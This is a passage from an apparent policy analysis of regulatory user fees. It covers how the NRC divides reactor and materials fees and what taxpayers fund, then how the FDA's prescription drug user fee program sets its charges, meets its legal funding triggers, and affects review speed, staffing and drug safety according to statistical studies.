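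The arrangement also divides the companies that pay. Applicants want to be billed for fewer hours, but owners of existing reactors gain nothing from faster reviews of other companies' designs unless Congress cuts the NRC's budget to match. Companies that want to lower the industry's total bill therefore have more reason to lobby Congress to cut that budget than to ask the NRC to bill fewer hours.

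Dividing a fixed total among licensees also protects the NRC's budget when the industry shrinks. If one of the 95 reactors closed and nothing else changed, the other 94 would each owe $5.613 million, about $59,000 more than before, and the NRC would collect the same total. It therefore has no immediate financial reason to keep a dangerous plant open. Fees for users of radioactive materials rose in fiscal 2026 through the same effect. The NRC said one of the main reasons was that Connecticut took over the licensing of most such users within its borders, leaving fewer to pay NRC fees.

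NEIMA limits this protection. As far as practicable, a reactor's annual fee may not exceed the fiscal 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, now $6.537 million. The current fee is almost $1 million below that cap. If the amount due from the class stayed at $527.6 million, 15 reactors would have to close before the fee passed the cap. The NRC would then have to both recover its budget and keep fees within the cap, and the fee provisions do not assign the shortfall to anyone. The commissioners could waive the cap for a year by telling Congress that the cap might compromise safety or security. They could also classify more work as excluded, or Congress could cut the budget.

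### What taxpayers pay for

Excluded activities are the part of the NRC's work that the law keeps out of fee recovery. Taxpayers pay for them through the rest of the agency's appropriation, so the cost does not pass to other licensees. The fiscal 2026 list has these items, in millions of dollars:

| Excluded activity | Cost |
|---|---|
| Support and oversight of states that license radioactive materials themselves | 24.9 |
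| International export and innovation work | 20.6 |
| Overhead left out of the reduced hourly rate | 19.4 |
| New rules and guidance for advanced reactors | 19.2 |
| General homeland security work | 14.4 |
| Fee exemption for nonprofit educational institutions | 13.7 |
| General decommissioning work outside the reactor and spent fuel classes | 10.4 |
| Fees not recovered from small businesses | 10.4 |
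| Research reactors, medical isotope plants and similar facilities | 7.5 |
| Uranium recovery and some unregistered users | 6.9 |
| Other | 5.3 |
| Total, after rounding | 152.6 |

Many of these activities benefit people who hold no NRC license, or licensees whom Congress or the agency has decided not to charge in full. For example, the NRC helps states that license their own hospitals and factories, but those hospitals and factories pay it no annual fee. If the NRC recovered the cost of this work through fees, its remaining licensees would have to pay for it.

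Congress wrote some exclusions into law, but NEIMA also lets the commissioners name additional "fee relief" activities, which make up half of the total. The commissioners can thus move costs from industry to taxpayers, and they could use this discretion to favor the industry. In fiscal 2026 they expanded the relief for research reactors and similar facilities from $1.3 million to $7.5 million, because only 2 of the 29 operating facilities pay annual fees and those two would otherwise have carried costs that arose from the whole group.

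The ADVANCE Act's new exclusion for international activities, which started at $20.6 million in fiscal 2026, seems to cover mostly work that taxpayers already funded. In fiscal 2025 the commissioners had excluded $31.4 million of international activities as fee relief, and in fiscal 2026 that item fell to $1.7 million.

The reduced hourly rate did change who pays. It applies to companies that have applied to license an advanced reactor, and to companies that have filed a plan for a future application. The law defines an advanced reactor broadly, as one with significant improvements over the commercial reactors under construction in January 2019. The rate covers only the salaries and benefits of direct staff in the reactor program:

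$282.8 million ÷ (1,236.6 staff × 1,481 hours) = $154 an hour

A 20,000-hour review costs an eligible applicant $3.08 million, compared with $6.74 million at the full rate. One commenter worried that existing licensees would have to make up the difference through their annual fees, but the law excludes the overhead left out of the discounted rate from fee recovery, so taxpayers cover it. The discount for companies that have yet to apply ends on September 30, 2030, but the one for applicants has no end date.

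According to the Harvard Law Review, the ADVANCE Act's greatest benefit to the nuclear industry is that it cuts the cost of regulatory review. This differs from the favors Stigler expected firms to seek, because cheaper reviews make it easier for new companies to compete with the owners of existing reactors. The NRC also has little financial reason to go easier on applicants who pay the lower rate, since taxpayers make up the difference.

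The same act authorizes prizes for several kinds of advanced reactor, including one for the first to receive an operating license. If Congress provides the money, the Department of Energy may reimburse the winner for the service fees it paid the NRC for the license. An applicant receives nothing if the NRC rejects its application, but the prize does not change the NRC's revenue in either case.

Since October 2026, fixed caps have also limited service fees for many kinds of review. The NRC has promised that licensees will not pay for overruns the applicant did not cause.

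### What licensees can contest

Service fees are the charges a company can most easily dispute. NEIMA requires the NRC to check invoices before sending them, to audit them, and to give companies a fair way to dispute errors. The first fee rule under the new formula changed the NRC's invoicing and created a standard form for disputes (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021). A company could use the form to object that the agency had billed it for hours spent on another project. The act provides for correcting billing errors, but not for refusing to pay because a reviewer asked too many questions.

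Licensees have fewer grounds to dispute annual fees. The law requires the NRC to divide them "fairly and equitably" among licensees and, as far as practicable, to relate them reasonably to the cost of regulation. A licensee can object that its class carries too large a share, or apply for an exemption. If it succeeds, the agency usually must collect the money from other licensees, unless the commissioners move the cost to taxpayers.

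Anyone can comment on the proposed rule before it becomes final. In 2026 the comment period ran from March 12 to April 13, and the NRC held a public meeting during that time. It received ten submissions and grouped the points they raised under 16 topics. Only two of the topics led the agency to change the text of the rule, and both changes were modest ones to the table of fee caps. The agency corrected the name of a type of document and added applications under a new set of licensing rules.

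Licensees cannot use this process to contest the size of the budget, although several commenters complained about it. Several also asked the NRC to lower annual fees with money left over from earlier years. The agency answered that it can do so only if Congress directs it to and cuts the new appropriation by the same amount. For fiscal 2026, Congress had directed the NRC to spend $12.4 million of leftover money on a university program but had not told it to use any of the rest to lower fees.

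## How drug user fees work

A drug company pays the FDA a flat fee when it applies to sell a new drug, and a yearly fee for each product it has on the market. NRC applicants, by contrast, pay by the hour. Congress created the drug fee system in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). The system's current five-year term expires on September 30, 2027.

### The 1992 bargain

When Congress passed the act, the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, also says that 70 percent of new medicines won approval abroad before they did in the United States. The FDA had too few reviewers to go faster, and during the wait companies lost sales and patients went without treatments.

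The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes user fees as an exchange. Companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA commits to performance goals, such as finishing reviews within a set time. Congress sets the fees by law, while the FDA negotiates the goals with the industry and lists them in a separate commitment letter.

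Drug companies also got some protection against the government diverting their fees to other uses. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drug applications, and the fees had to add to tax funding instead of replacing it. Congress has since let the FDA spend fees on more than these reviews. The rule about tax funding is still in force, but it now requires much less than it appears to.

### The two fees

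For the program's first 25 years, fees on applications, factories and products each raised a third of its revenue. Since fiscal 2018, application fees have been set to raise 20 percent and yearly "program fees" on approved products the other 80 percent. The number of applications varies a lot from year to year, while the number of products on sale changes little. The Congressional Research Service gives this as the reason for a similar change to generic drug fees in 2017.

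An application that needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness costs twice as much as one that does not. The program fee applies to each strength of a drug in its final form, up to a limit of five fees per approved application. A company that sells a pill in three strengths therefore pays three fees.

The application fee is due on submission. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, a company gets 75 percent back if the agency refuses to accept the application for review or the company withdraws it before that decision. After that, the FDA may choose to give a refund, but only if reviewers have done no substantial work. If the FDA turns the drug down, it keeps the fee, but the company can resubmit the application without paying again.

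A refusal therefore costs the FDA no revenue, although it may bring another round of work with no new fee. Approval does not raise the agency's revenue target, even though the new product will owe a program fee every year, because the FDA sets each year's fees by dividing the target among the expected payers. In fiscal 2025 it expected 2,929 program fees of $403,889 each, so one more product would have lowered everyone's fee by about $138. Like the NRC's annual fees, this arrangement gives the agency almost no direct financial reason to favor a particular applicant. If fees make the FDA more lenient, they more likely do so through the program's renewal every five years.

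The FDA pools the fees it collects, so a company's fee does not pay specifically for its own review. The agency describes the charges as "not a fee for service". Staff record how they spend their time so that fees pay only for time spent on permitted work. If a chemist spends three days a week on new drugs and two on generic ones, new-drug fees can cover three fifths of the chemist's salary.

Many applicants pay no application fee. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt, and a small business can get a waiver for its first application. The FDA can also waive fees to protect public health, or where a fee would be a serious barrier to innovation. The agency counts applications in "full application equivalents", with an application without clinical data counting as half. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, applicants paid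 fees on 68 full application equivalents in fiscal 2025 and paid none on another 51.25, of which 39.25 were for rare-disease drugs.

Other companies pay for these exemptions, because the revenue target does not fall when a company is excused. If the 2025 target had been spread over all 119.25 applications, the fee would have been about $2.5 million instead of $4.3 million. The waivers favor newcomers at the expense of larger companies, contrary to what Stigler's theory predicts. For example, a start-up with one drug for a rare disease gets its review free.

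### From the revenue target to a company's bill

The law set the program's base revenue for fiscal 2023 at $1.15 billion and gave a formula for later years. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) shows each step of the calculation. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and rounding makes the total differ slightly from the sum.

| Step | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from the previous year | 1,358.8 |
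| Inflation, at 4.1167% | 55.9 |
| Recruiting and keeping scientific staff | 4.0 |
| Extra reviewers for a heavier workload | 1.5 |
| New posts agreed at the last renewal | 14.2 |
| Topping up the reserve | 5.0 |
| Other costs of what was agreed at the last renewal | 39.4 |
| Revenue target | 1,478.7 |

The inflation step combines two rates. The FDA's average cost per employee had been rising by 3.8539 percent a year, and pay and benefits made up 62.864 percent of the cost of drug review. Local consumer prices had been rising by 4.5616 percent a year, and the formula applies that rate to everything else:

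3.8539% × 0.62864 + 4.5616% × 0.37136 = 4.1167%

Most increases are permanent because each year's base is the previous year's target, minus only the reserve adjustment and the direct costs in the last row. Once the formula adds money for a reviewer, that money stays in the base and grows with inflation.

The workload step links the fees most closely to the number of reviewers. The FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and other submissions it will receive, converts them into staff-years of work, and compares the result with the staff it has. For fiscal 2025, the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research forecast a need for 2,078 staff-years of direct review work and expected to have 2,055. Managers then cut the gap of 23 to 4, partly because other planned posts overlapped with it. At $380,675 each, the four posts added $1.5 million to the target. The Center for Biologics Evaluation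 and Research had a gap of 15 but requested no extra money. Managers had also been cautious in fiscal 2023, when the drug center forecast a gap of 151 and took money for 27.

To get the application fee, the FDA divided 20 percent of the target by the average number of paying applications over the previous ten years:

$295.748 million ÷ 68.619 = $4,310,002

It divided the other 80 percent by the number of program fees it expected to collect, after waivers and exemptions:

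$1,182.992 million ÷ 2,929 = $403,889

The FDA has since published the rates for the next two years.

| Fee | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,310,002 | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,155,001 | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Program fee, per product | $403,889 | $442,213 | $416,857 |

At the 2027 rates, a company with a new pill in three strengths pays $4.6 million to apply for FDA approval. If the pill is approved, the company then pays about $1.25 million a year for as long as all three strengths stay on the market.

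The target is a forecast, and the FDA bears the risk of missing it. In fiscal 2024, application fees were 25 percent below the estimate, and higher program fees made up almost all of the difference. In 2025, the number of applications subject to fees was almost exactly as forecast, but companies paid the program fee on only 2,781 products, compared with a forecast of 2,929. Fees due for that year were about 4 percent below the target.

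### Three legal conditions

The FDA may collect and spend drug fees only if it meets three conditions each year. Two require a minimum level of tax funding, and the other requires permission from Congress. The table shows the status of each condition in fiscal 2025.

| Condition | Requirement | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Tax money that Congress gives the whole FDA for salaries and expenses | At least $1,593.7 million | $3,522.2 million |
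| Amount of drug fees named in an appropriation act | Any amount | $1,422.1 million, plus any excess collected |
| Tax money that the FDA spends on drug review (the spending trigger) | At least $287.6 million | $399.0 million |

The FDA needs an appropriation to spend the fees it collects. In seven of the years from 1998 to 2009, it collected more than the appropriation act allowed, and it still cannot spend the extra $78.9 million. Later acts have let the agency spend whatever it collects above the stated amount.

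The spending trigger is supposed to stop Congress from letting fees replace taxes. It takes what the FDA spent on drug review from taxes in fiscal 1997 and adjusts it for consumer prices, which had risen by about 94 percent:

$147.96 million × 1.943594 = $287.6 million

The FDA spent $1,758.6 million on drug review in 2025, so the trigger guaranteed tax funding for only 16 percent of that. Tax-funded spending could have fallen by $111 million, or 28 percent, without breaching the trigger. If it had fallen that far while fee spending stayed the same, the fee share would have risen from 77 to 83 percent.

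The floor is low because it rises only with prices, while the fee formula also accounts for workload, new posts and the FDA's own pay costs. A trigger that kept the tax share at its fiscal 2021 level of 26 percent would have required $457 million in 2025, $58 million more than the FDA spent from tax money. The condition on the agency's whole budget is even weaker, since Congress could cut that appropriation by more than half and still meet it.

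Triggers can also affect work that fees don't fund. The FDA's other fee programs have similar rules, so when tax money is short, the agency must protect the spending those rules require or lose the use of the fees as well. In August 2025, the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026* reported, citing agency sources, that a House budget bill might force the FDA to cut programs without fees to meet its triggers. Rules meant to preserve public funding would then shift public money toward work that industry also pays for.

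### What the accounts show

In fiscal 1993, the program's first year, fees covered 7 percent of its cost. The FDA's accounts for the last five completed years show how much that share has changed. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Fees spent | Taxes spent | Fee share | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,109.2 | 389.9 | 74% | 4,461 |
| 2022 | 1,129.7 | 350.9 | 76% | 4,582 |
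| 2023 | 1,251.4 | 435.3 | 74% | 4,807 |
| 2024 | 1,377.2 | 395.0 | 78% | 5,001 |
| 2025 | 1,359.7 | 399.0 | 77% | 5,153 |

Annual spending on drug review rose by $260 million between 2021 and 2025, and fees supplied about 96 percent of the increase. Fees have not replaced taxes in the sense the law forbids, because the FDA spends slightly more tax money on drug review than in 2021. But inflation has reduced what that money can buy.

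Up to 2024, the money paid for more staff. Total spending rose by 18 percent in three years, and staff-years rose by 12 percent. Much of the gap reflects higher pay, since the FDA's average cost per employee rose by nearly 12 percent between 2021 and 2023 alone. The accounts do not show whether Congress would have paid for those people without the fees, but its contribution over the same period gives little reason to think it would have.

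The FDA has also built up a larger reserve of unspent fees, which carry over to later years. The reserve rose from $276 million at the end of fiscal 2023 to $414 million at the end of fiscal 2025. That is more than at the end of any earlier five-year round, but it is not the largest relative to spending. The agency held $350 million at the end of fiscal 2017, when it had been spending an average of $788 million in fees a year.

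A reserve lets drug reviews continue if Congress fails to pass a budget on time. The law requires the FDA to plan for a reserve of at least 10 weeks of operating costs and to lower its fees if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks. The agency raised its 2025 fees by $5 million because it expected to start the year with 9.8 weeks in reserve. It finished the year with 11.5, mainly because operating costs such as contracts fell by a third, which the FDA describes as partly a one-time reduction. Payroll rose, so the larger reserve did not come mainly from unpaid salaries.

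### Fees and staff in 2025

The FDA laid off employees in 2025, including some who worked on drug reviews. Yet it recorded 152 more staff-years on the drug program that year than in 2024, and fee-funded payroll rose 5.8 percent, from $918 million to $972 million. Industry negotiators asked the agency to explain, and the FDA (2026) published its answers in the minutes of a meeting on February 19, 2026.

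Staff-years measure paid hours over a whole year, not the number of people employed at its end. The FDA hired heavily in 2024 and the first quarter of fiscal 2025, and those employees added to the total before the layoffs. Employees on administrative leave, who were paid but did not work, also counted.

An invented office shows how far the two measures can diverge. It grows steadily from 80 people to 100 during one year, which gives it an average of 90 staff-years. Halfway through the next year it sends 20 people home on paid leave, and three months later they leave for good. The accounts for the second year show

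80 + 20 × 0.75 = 95 staff-years

of paid time, five more than the year before. But the office got only 90 staff-years of work (80 + 20 × 0.5), and it ends the year with 80 people. The layoffs do not appear in full until the third year, when the figure drops to 80. The FDA likewise told the negotiators that it expected its own total to fall over the following two years.

The total also hides differences between parts of the agency. The drug center, which does most of the reviewing, lost 41 staff-years in 2025, while the biologics center gained 96 and headquarters gained 123. The FDA said that laboratory staff had moved to headquarters from its inspections office, but that office shrank by only 30 staff-years, so the move explains the whole increase only if the office was also adding people. Later comparisons will be harder because the FDA (2026) has been moving many support functions from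 the centers to a shared organization. A center's numbers might then fall because it has fewer reviewers, or only because its personnel office is counted elsewhere.

Payroll is also a poor guide to the number of reviewers. According to the FDA, payroll rose because of a 5.2 percent pay raise in 2024, the earlier hiring, payouts for unused leave, and severance for laid-off staff, which pays for no additional work. At a meeting on February 24, industry representatives objected that drug fees were meant to support drug review and that severance was not a permitted expense. The FDA (2026) replied that it was permitted, that the law required the agency to pay it, and that the cuts would allow lower fees in future, but the representatives pointed out that they had not asked for the layoffs.

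The FDA also filled just one of the four reviewer posts that the workload step had added for 2025. Four posts are too few to show much in a program of this size. The 352 new posts that the last renewal provided for over five years are a much better measure of whether the fees produced the promised staff.

The rise in staff-years in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that the FDA had more people reviewing drugs, and the drug center probably had fewer by the end of the year. The FDA had money for staff, as its reserve shows. Fees can protect an agency from a legislature that will not fund staff, but they did not stop the executive branch from dismissing staff the fees already paid for.

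### What the FDA may buy with fees

The 1992 law let the FDA spend fees only on work done between a company's application and the agency's decision. This work included assessing the evidence, writing to the company about deficiencies in the application, and inspecting the company's factories. The FDA had to use tax money for any work before the application or after the decision. This restriction led to the staffing imbalance that the National Academies committee described.

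Congress widened the definition in the renewals of 1997, 2002 and 2007. Fees can now pay for work on a drug from laboratory research and clinical trials through to its years on the market. For drugs already on sale, the permitted uses include:

- collecting and analyzing reports of side effects;
- developing databases and other tools to detect safety problems;
- requiring companies to run further studies or change a drug's label;
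- enforcing plans to manage a drug's known risks.

Drug fees can now pay for safety monitoring after approval. In fiscal 2025 the FDA spent $10 million in drug fees on Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of approved medical products, including $2.4 million on analyzing particular safety issues. The $10 million is less than 1 percent of all fee spending, but it leaves out the salaries of safety staff, which the accounts do not separate from those of reviewers. The accounts therefore do not show how much safety monitoring the fees pay for in total.

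The FDA does not have to divide the money from user fees in any particular way. Managers who are short of reviewers and have a goal date to meet can put most of the pooled fees into reviews.

The FDA cannot use drug fees to check advertisements once a drug is on sale, or to inspect factories for reasons unconnected with an application, unless it is enforcing specific safety requirements. Nor can it use them for most other work to check that companies obey the rules after approval. Taxes or another fee, such as the one for generic drugs, must fund this work. According to the Congressional Research Service, tax funding for the FDA's whole human drugs program was slightly lower in fiscal 2026 than in 2021, while its income from fees of all kinds rose by 39 percent. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut this tax funding by about 8 percent, to $632 million.

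## Statistical studies of review speed and staffing

Drug reviews became much faster after the fees began. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), an audit requested by a Senate committee considering the program's renewal, found that the median time from application to approval for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For priority drugs, which the FDA expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments, it fell from 21 months to 6. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows that approval times have mostly stayed near those levels.

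| Year | Standard, median months | Priority, median months |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 27 | 21 |
| 1995 | 18 | 5 |
| 1997 | 15 | 6 |
| 2001 | 14 | 6 |
| 2016 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| 2020 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| 2023 (estimate) | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The rows up to 2001 leave out biologics, and the later ones include them.

The latest medians match the FDA's deadlines. For biologics and for drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA promises to decide 90 percent of priority applications within 6 months and 90 percent of standard ones within 10. It starts counting after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the deadlines fall 8 and 12 months after submission. The agency met all ten of its review goals for applications it received in fiscal 2024. It attributes the longer times in 2023 partly to a larger share of applications whose deadlines ran from the end of the 60-day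 check, many of which also had three-month extensions.

The FDA can also meet a deadline by sending the company a list of the application's faults to fix before it applies again. Of the standard applications that the FDA approved in fiscal 1998, 54 percent succeeded in the first round of review, but by 2001 only 37 percent did. According to GAO, both the agency and the industry acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the FDA could meet its goals. The median approval time for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2000, although the deadlines had become shorter. Deadlines thus sometimes made the FDA less lenient, because it refused applications that it might have approved with a few more weeks of review. The first-round share has since recovered, and the FDA's preliminary figure for standard applications from fiscal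 2024 is 68 percent.

### How much of the fall the fees caused

Approval times were already falling before 1992, so a simple comparison of the years before and after gives the fees too much credit. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, tried to separate the effect of the fee program from the earlier trend. They used 662 drugs that companies had submitted between October 1979 and September 2002 and that the FDA later approved. Their main equation has this form, where T is a drug's approval time in months:

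ln T = a − 0.017t − 0.076F₁ − 0.036F₂ + controls

Here t counts fiscal years from 1980 and captures the long-run trend, which is a fall of about 1.7 percent a year. F₁ counts the years since the fees began for drugs submitted during the first five-year program, and F₂ does the same for drugs submitted during the second. Each is zero for all other drugs. The controls include priority status, the type of disease, and whether the company was American.

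For a drug submitted in fiscal 2002, the tenth year of fees, F₂ is 10. The equation multiplies the time the drug would otherwise have taken by e^(−0.036 × 10), or about 0.70. On the old trend alone, an average drug would have taken 20.4 months, so the prediction with fees is

20.4 × 0.70 ≈ 14.2 months.

The predicted review time was 24.2 months in 1991 and had fallen by 10 months by 2002. The trend accounts for 3.8 months of that fall and the fee program for 6.2 months, or 62 percent. Most of the program's effect came in its first five years.

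This division depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, and it is not very stable. When Berndt and colleagues added measures of how long the FDA had lacked a confirmed commissioner during each review, in one version the background trend turned upward and the estimated effect of the fees grew. The researchers called these results fragile, partly because industry and agency staff doubted that a missing commissioner would slow everyday reviews.

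AIDS activism makes the effect of the fees harder to isolate. In the years before 1992, activists demanded faster approvals, and their pressure helped bring about the fee law but could also have sped up reviews without any fees. The equation accounts for some of this by comparing drugs within disease categories. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), a follow-up study by the same team, found that AIDS drugs took less than half as long as otherwise similar biologics. But if the activists also changed how reviewers handled other diseases from about 1992 onward, the estimated effect of the fees would wrongly include that change.

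### Staff, deadlines and the source of the money

The fee program brought new money, new deadlines and a new payer at the same time. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) asked whether it mattered who paid for the FDA's staff. They studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, using a method that estimates how a drug's chance of approval changes as its review goes on. Reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. Carpenter and colleagues also concluded that the FDA could have achieved nearly all of the reduction in review times by redirecting its existing funds, according to the summary of their study in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026).

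The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 additional staff is plausible for modest changes in staff. The drug center grew from 1,408 full-time equivalents in 1992 to 1,780 in 2000, according to Olson (2002). At that rate, the 372 additional staff would shorten reviews by about 12 months, close to the actual fall in the median for standard drugs. But across the whole FDA, the number of people working on drug and biologic reviews rose by 1,069 over the same years. That increase would shorten reviews by 35 months, which is more than the average review took before the staff grew. The result therefore depends on which staff one counts, and each additional reviewer must help less as the queue shrinks.

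Olson, an economist, used yearly averages for 1971 to 1998 and reached a different conclusion. After accounting for the FDA's budget, its staff and the number of applications, Olson found reviews were still 34 to 35 percent shorter under the fee program, a reduction that more staff could not explain. Before the fees, reviews had tended to be slower in years with more staff. Olson argues that the program gave managers a reason to hurry, since Congress might not renew the fees if the FDA missed its goals.

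This analysis has only 28 yearly observations and represents the whole reform with a single variable that switches on when the fees begin. Anything else that sped up reviews from that time on, including pressure from AIDS activists, would add to the 34 percent. The variable also cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of industry paying.

Two episodes before 1992 provide a rough test of deadlines and money separately. A 1962 law required the FDA to review each application within 180 days but gave it no incentive to comply, and the agency seldom if ever did. Congress later raised the FDA's budget several times without setting enforceable deadlines, and review times barely fell. After 1992 the agency had both more money and deadlines with consequences, and reviews sped up within two years. This suggests that money and deadlines worked better together. Congress could have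 attached the same deadlines to tax money but never did, so researchers cannot directly test whether the money had to come from drug companies.

### Whether larger payers got faster reviews

In *Regulating the Regulators*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Peña Brown (2020) compared each company's total fees with the review times of its drugs and found little or no association, but cautioned that the result needs much more research. Companies pay more mainly because they submit more applications and sell more products, so those that pay more also tend to be larger and more experienced. Size or experience could speed up their reviews even without favoritism, and favoritism could speed them up further, so the lack of an association is mildly reassuring.

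Among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, before the fees began, Olson found faster reviews for companies that were larger, spent more on research or had more experience with the FDA. Among drugs approved from 1993 to 1995, these traits no longer had a measurable effect on review speed. Foreign companies still got faster reviews than American ones, but by a smaller margin. Deadlines that apply to every applicant could explain the change, because they leave reviewers less freedom to favor familiar companies.

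In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 to find out why large companies had an advantage. They traced it mainly to two causes that don't require a company to have bought influence: reviewers knew these companies from earlier applications, and the FDA moved faster on the first drugs for a disease.

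These studies test only for favors to particular companies. If pressure over renewal led the agency to lower its standards for everyone, comparing large and small payers would not reveal it.

### The cost to the FDA's other work

The fees gave the FDA more capacity to review drugs, but GAO found that the agency's total staff was no larger in fiscal 2000 than in fiscal 1992.

| Full-time equivalents | 1992 | 2000 | Change |
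|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and biologic review | 1,277 | 2,346 | +1,069 |
| All other FDA work | 7,736 | 6,571 | −1,165 |
| Total | 9,013 | 8,917 | −96 |

The other work included food safety, medical devices and generic drugs. The FDA told Congress, for example, that it was inspecting fewer device manufacturers and no longer routinely inspected those that made lower-risk products.

FDA officials gave two reasons. First, between fiscal 1994 and 2001, the agency had to pay for about $250 million in raises for which Congress had not increased its appropriation. Second, officials could not tell until the end of each year exactly how much tax money they had spent on drug review, so to be safe they spent more than the spending trigger required. The excess came to about $107 million over nine years.

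The unfunded raises were thus the larger problem, and the fees did not cause them. But the trigger limited how far the FDA could cut drug review to pay for the raises, so other programs bore the cost. In fiscal 1997 the FDA, out of caution, spent 18 percent more than the trigger required. Congress then made that year's spending the new minimum, which raised it from $126 million to $148 million in a single year.

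The reviewers were under strain. The 1997 renewal added deadlines for meeting companies and answering their questions while drugs were in development. A meeting with reviewers from every discipline took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, and the FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings of all kinds in fiscal 2001. Reviewers at the biologics center spent about 12 days a year on training and professional development, although the agency recommended 20. From 1998 to 2000, an average of 14.1 percent of the FDA's mathematical statisticians left each year, compared with 3.7 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The rates for medical officers were 10.5 percent at the FDA and 4.7 percent at the NIH.

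GAO suggested that the workload might have contributed to these departures. FDA officials also blamed the drug industry's higher salaries for experienced reviewers, which would have attracted them with or without fees. GAO had no comparable figures from before 1992, so it could not determine whether turnover rose under the fee program.

### Withdrawals from the market

Faster reviews might have let more dangerous drugs through. GAO took the drugs with a new active ingredient approved in each period and calculated the share that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

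| Years of approval | Share later withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 5.34% |

The withdrawal rate more than tripled between the first and second fee programs, but it had also been high in the 1980s, before the fees. Companies withdrew 6 of 193 drugs (3.1 percent) in the eight years before the fees and 9 of 259 (3.5 percent) in the next eight. With one fewer withdrawal in the second period, both rates would have been 3.1 percent. The FDA objected that these figures showed no real increase. GAO acknowledged that small numbers could distort the rates but stood by its analysis.

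Newer drugs have had less time to be withdrawn, and these percentages do not correct for that. In 2005 Berndt's team published a comparison that corrected for it by tracking how long each drug stayed on the market. Philipson and colleagues report that the difference between drugs from before and after the fee law was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). They concede that withdrawals are so rare that such a test could easily miss a real change. With samples the size of GAO's, even a doubling of the true withdrawal rate from 3 to 6 percent would produce a significant result only about one time in three. The fee law passed in 1992 but took effect in practice only in 1993, and moving a few drugs from one period to the other can also alter the comparison.

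A withdrawal is also an imperfect sign of a bad approval. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until safer alternatives were available. The allergy drug Seldane was dangerous when taken with medicines its label warned against. As more new drugs went on sale first in the United States, American patients were more often the first to suffer side effects that doctors elsewhere would once have discovered.

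Philipson and colleagues also compared the value of faster review with the harm from withdrawn drugs. They used sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, or 180,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. They estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the fee program and later withdrew. At $300,000 per life-year, another value they considered, the lower estimate of the benefit falls to 60,000 life-years, barely more than their upper limit on the loss. That limit also counts only deaths reported for withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out any harm from drugs that worked poorly or injured patients but stayed on the market.

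### Why speed does not measure leniency

Shorter reviews are good evidence that the FDA gained capacity to review drugs, but weak evidence of how much proof it demanded. Forrest and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies published from 1990 to 2025 on how factors other than clinical evidence affect FDA approvals. They found only 15, ten of which used speed as a main outcome. Carpenter led five of the 15 and Olson three, and some of their studies drew on the same drugs, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

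The other five studies examined the FDA's decisions, mostly how often the agency followed its outside advisers. They cover various years between 2000 and 2021, so none can compare decisions under the fee program with earlier ones. One of the ten speed studies also examined safety and linked approvals just before a deadline to more problems later.

The approval rate is a more direct but ambiguous sign of leniency. Olson reports that the FDA eventually approved about 66 percent of applications before the fees and about 80 percent of those submitted from 1993 to 1995. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the rate rose only from 76 to 81 percent. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but a fee of $100,000 or more could also have discouraged companies from submitting weak applications, which would raise the approval rate even if the FDA's standards stayed the same.

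Forrest and colleagues point out that few of the 15 studies accounted for the clinical evidence behind each application. Without that evidence, a researcher cannot tell whether reviewers lowered their standards or companies submitted better drugs.

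## Statistical studies of drug safety after approval

If fees and deadlines made the FDA less careful, some of the damage should appear after approval, when far more patients take a drug than in trials. Researchers have compared drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and drugs approved after 1992 with earlier ones. In both comparisons, they have found more safety problems among the drugs reviewed more hurriedly. FDA economists dispute the finding about deadlines, and neither comparison can show whether it mattered that drug companies were paying.

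### What the outcome measures miss

Withdrawal from the market is the most serious and rarest outcome. NEJM Clinician (2002) summarized a study of 548 drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA approved from 1975 through 1999. Companies had withdrawn 16 of them, or 3 percent, and half of those withdrawals came within two years of launch. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* says that withdrawals can depend on factors other than safety, and proposes counting boxed warnings instead.

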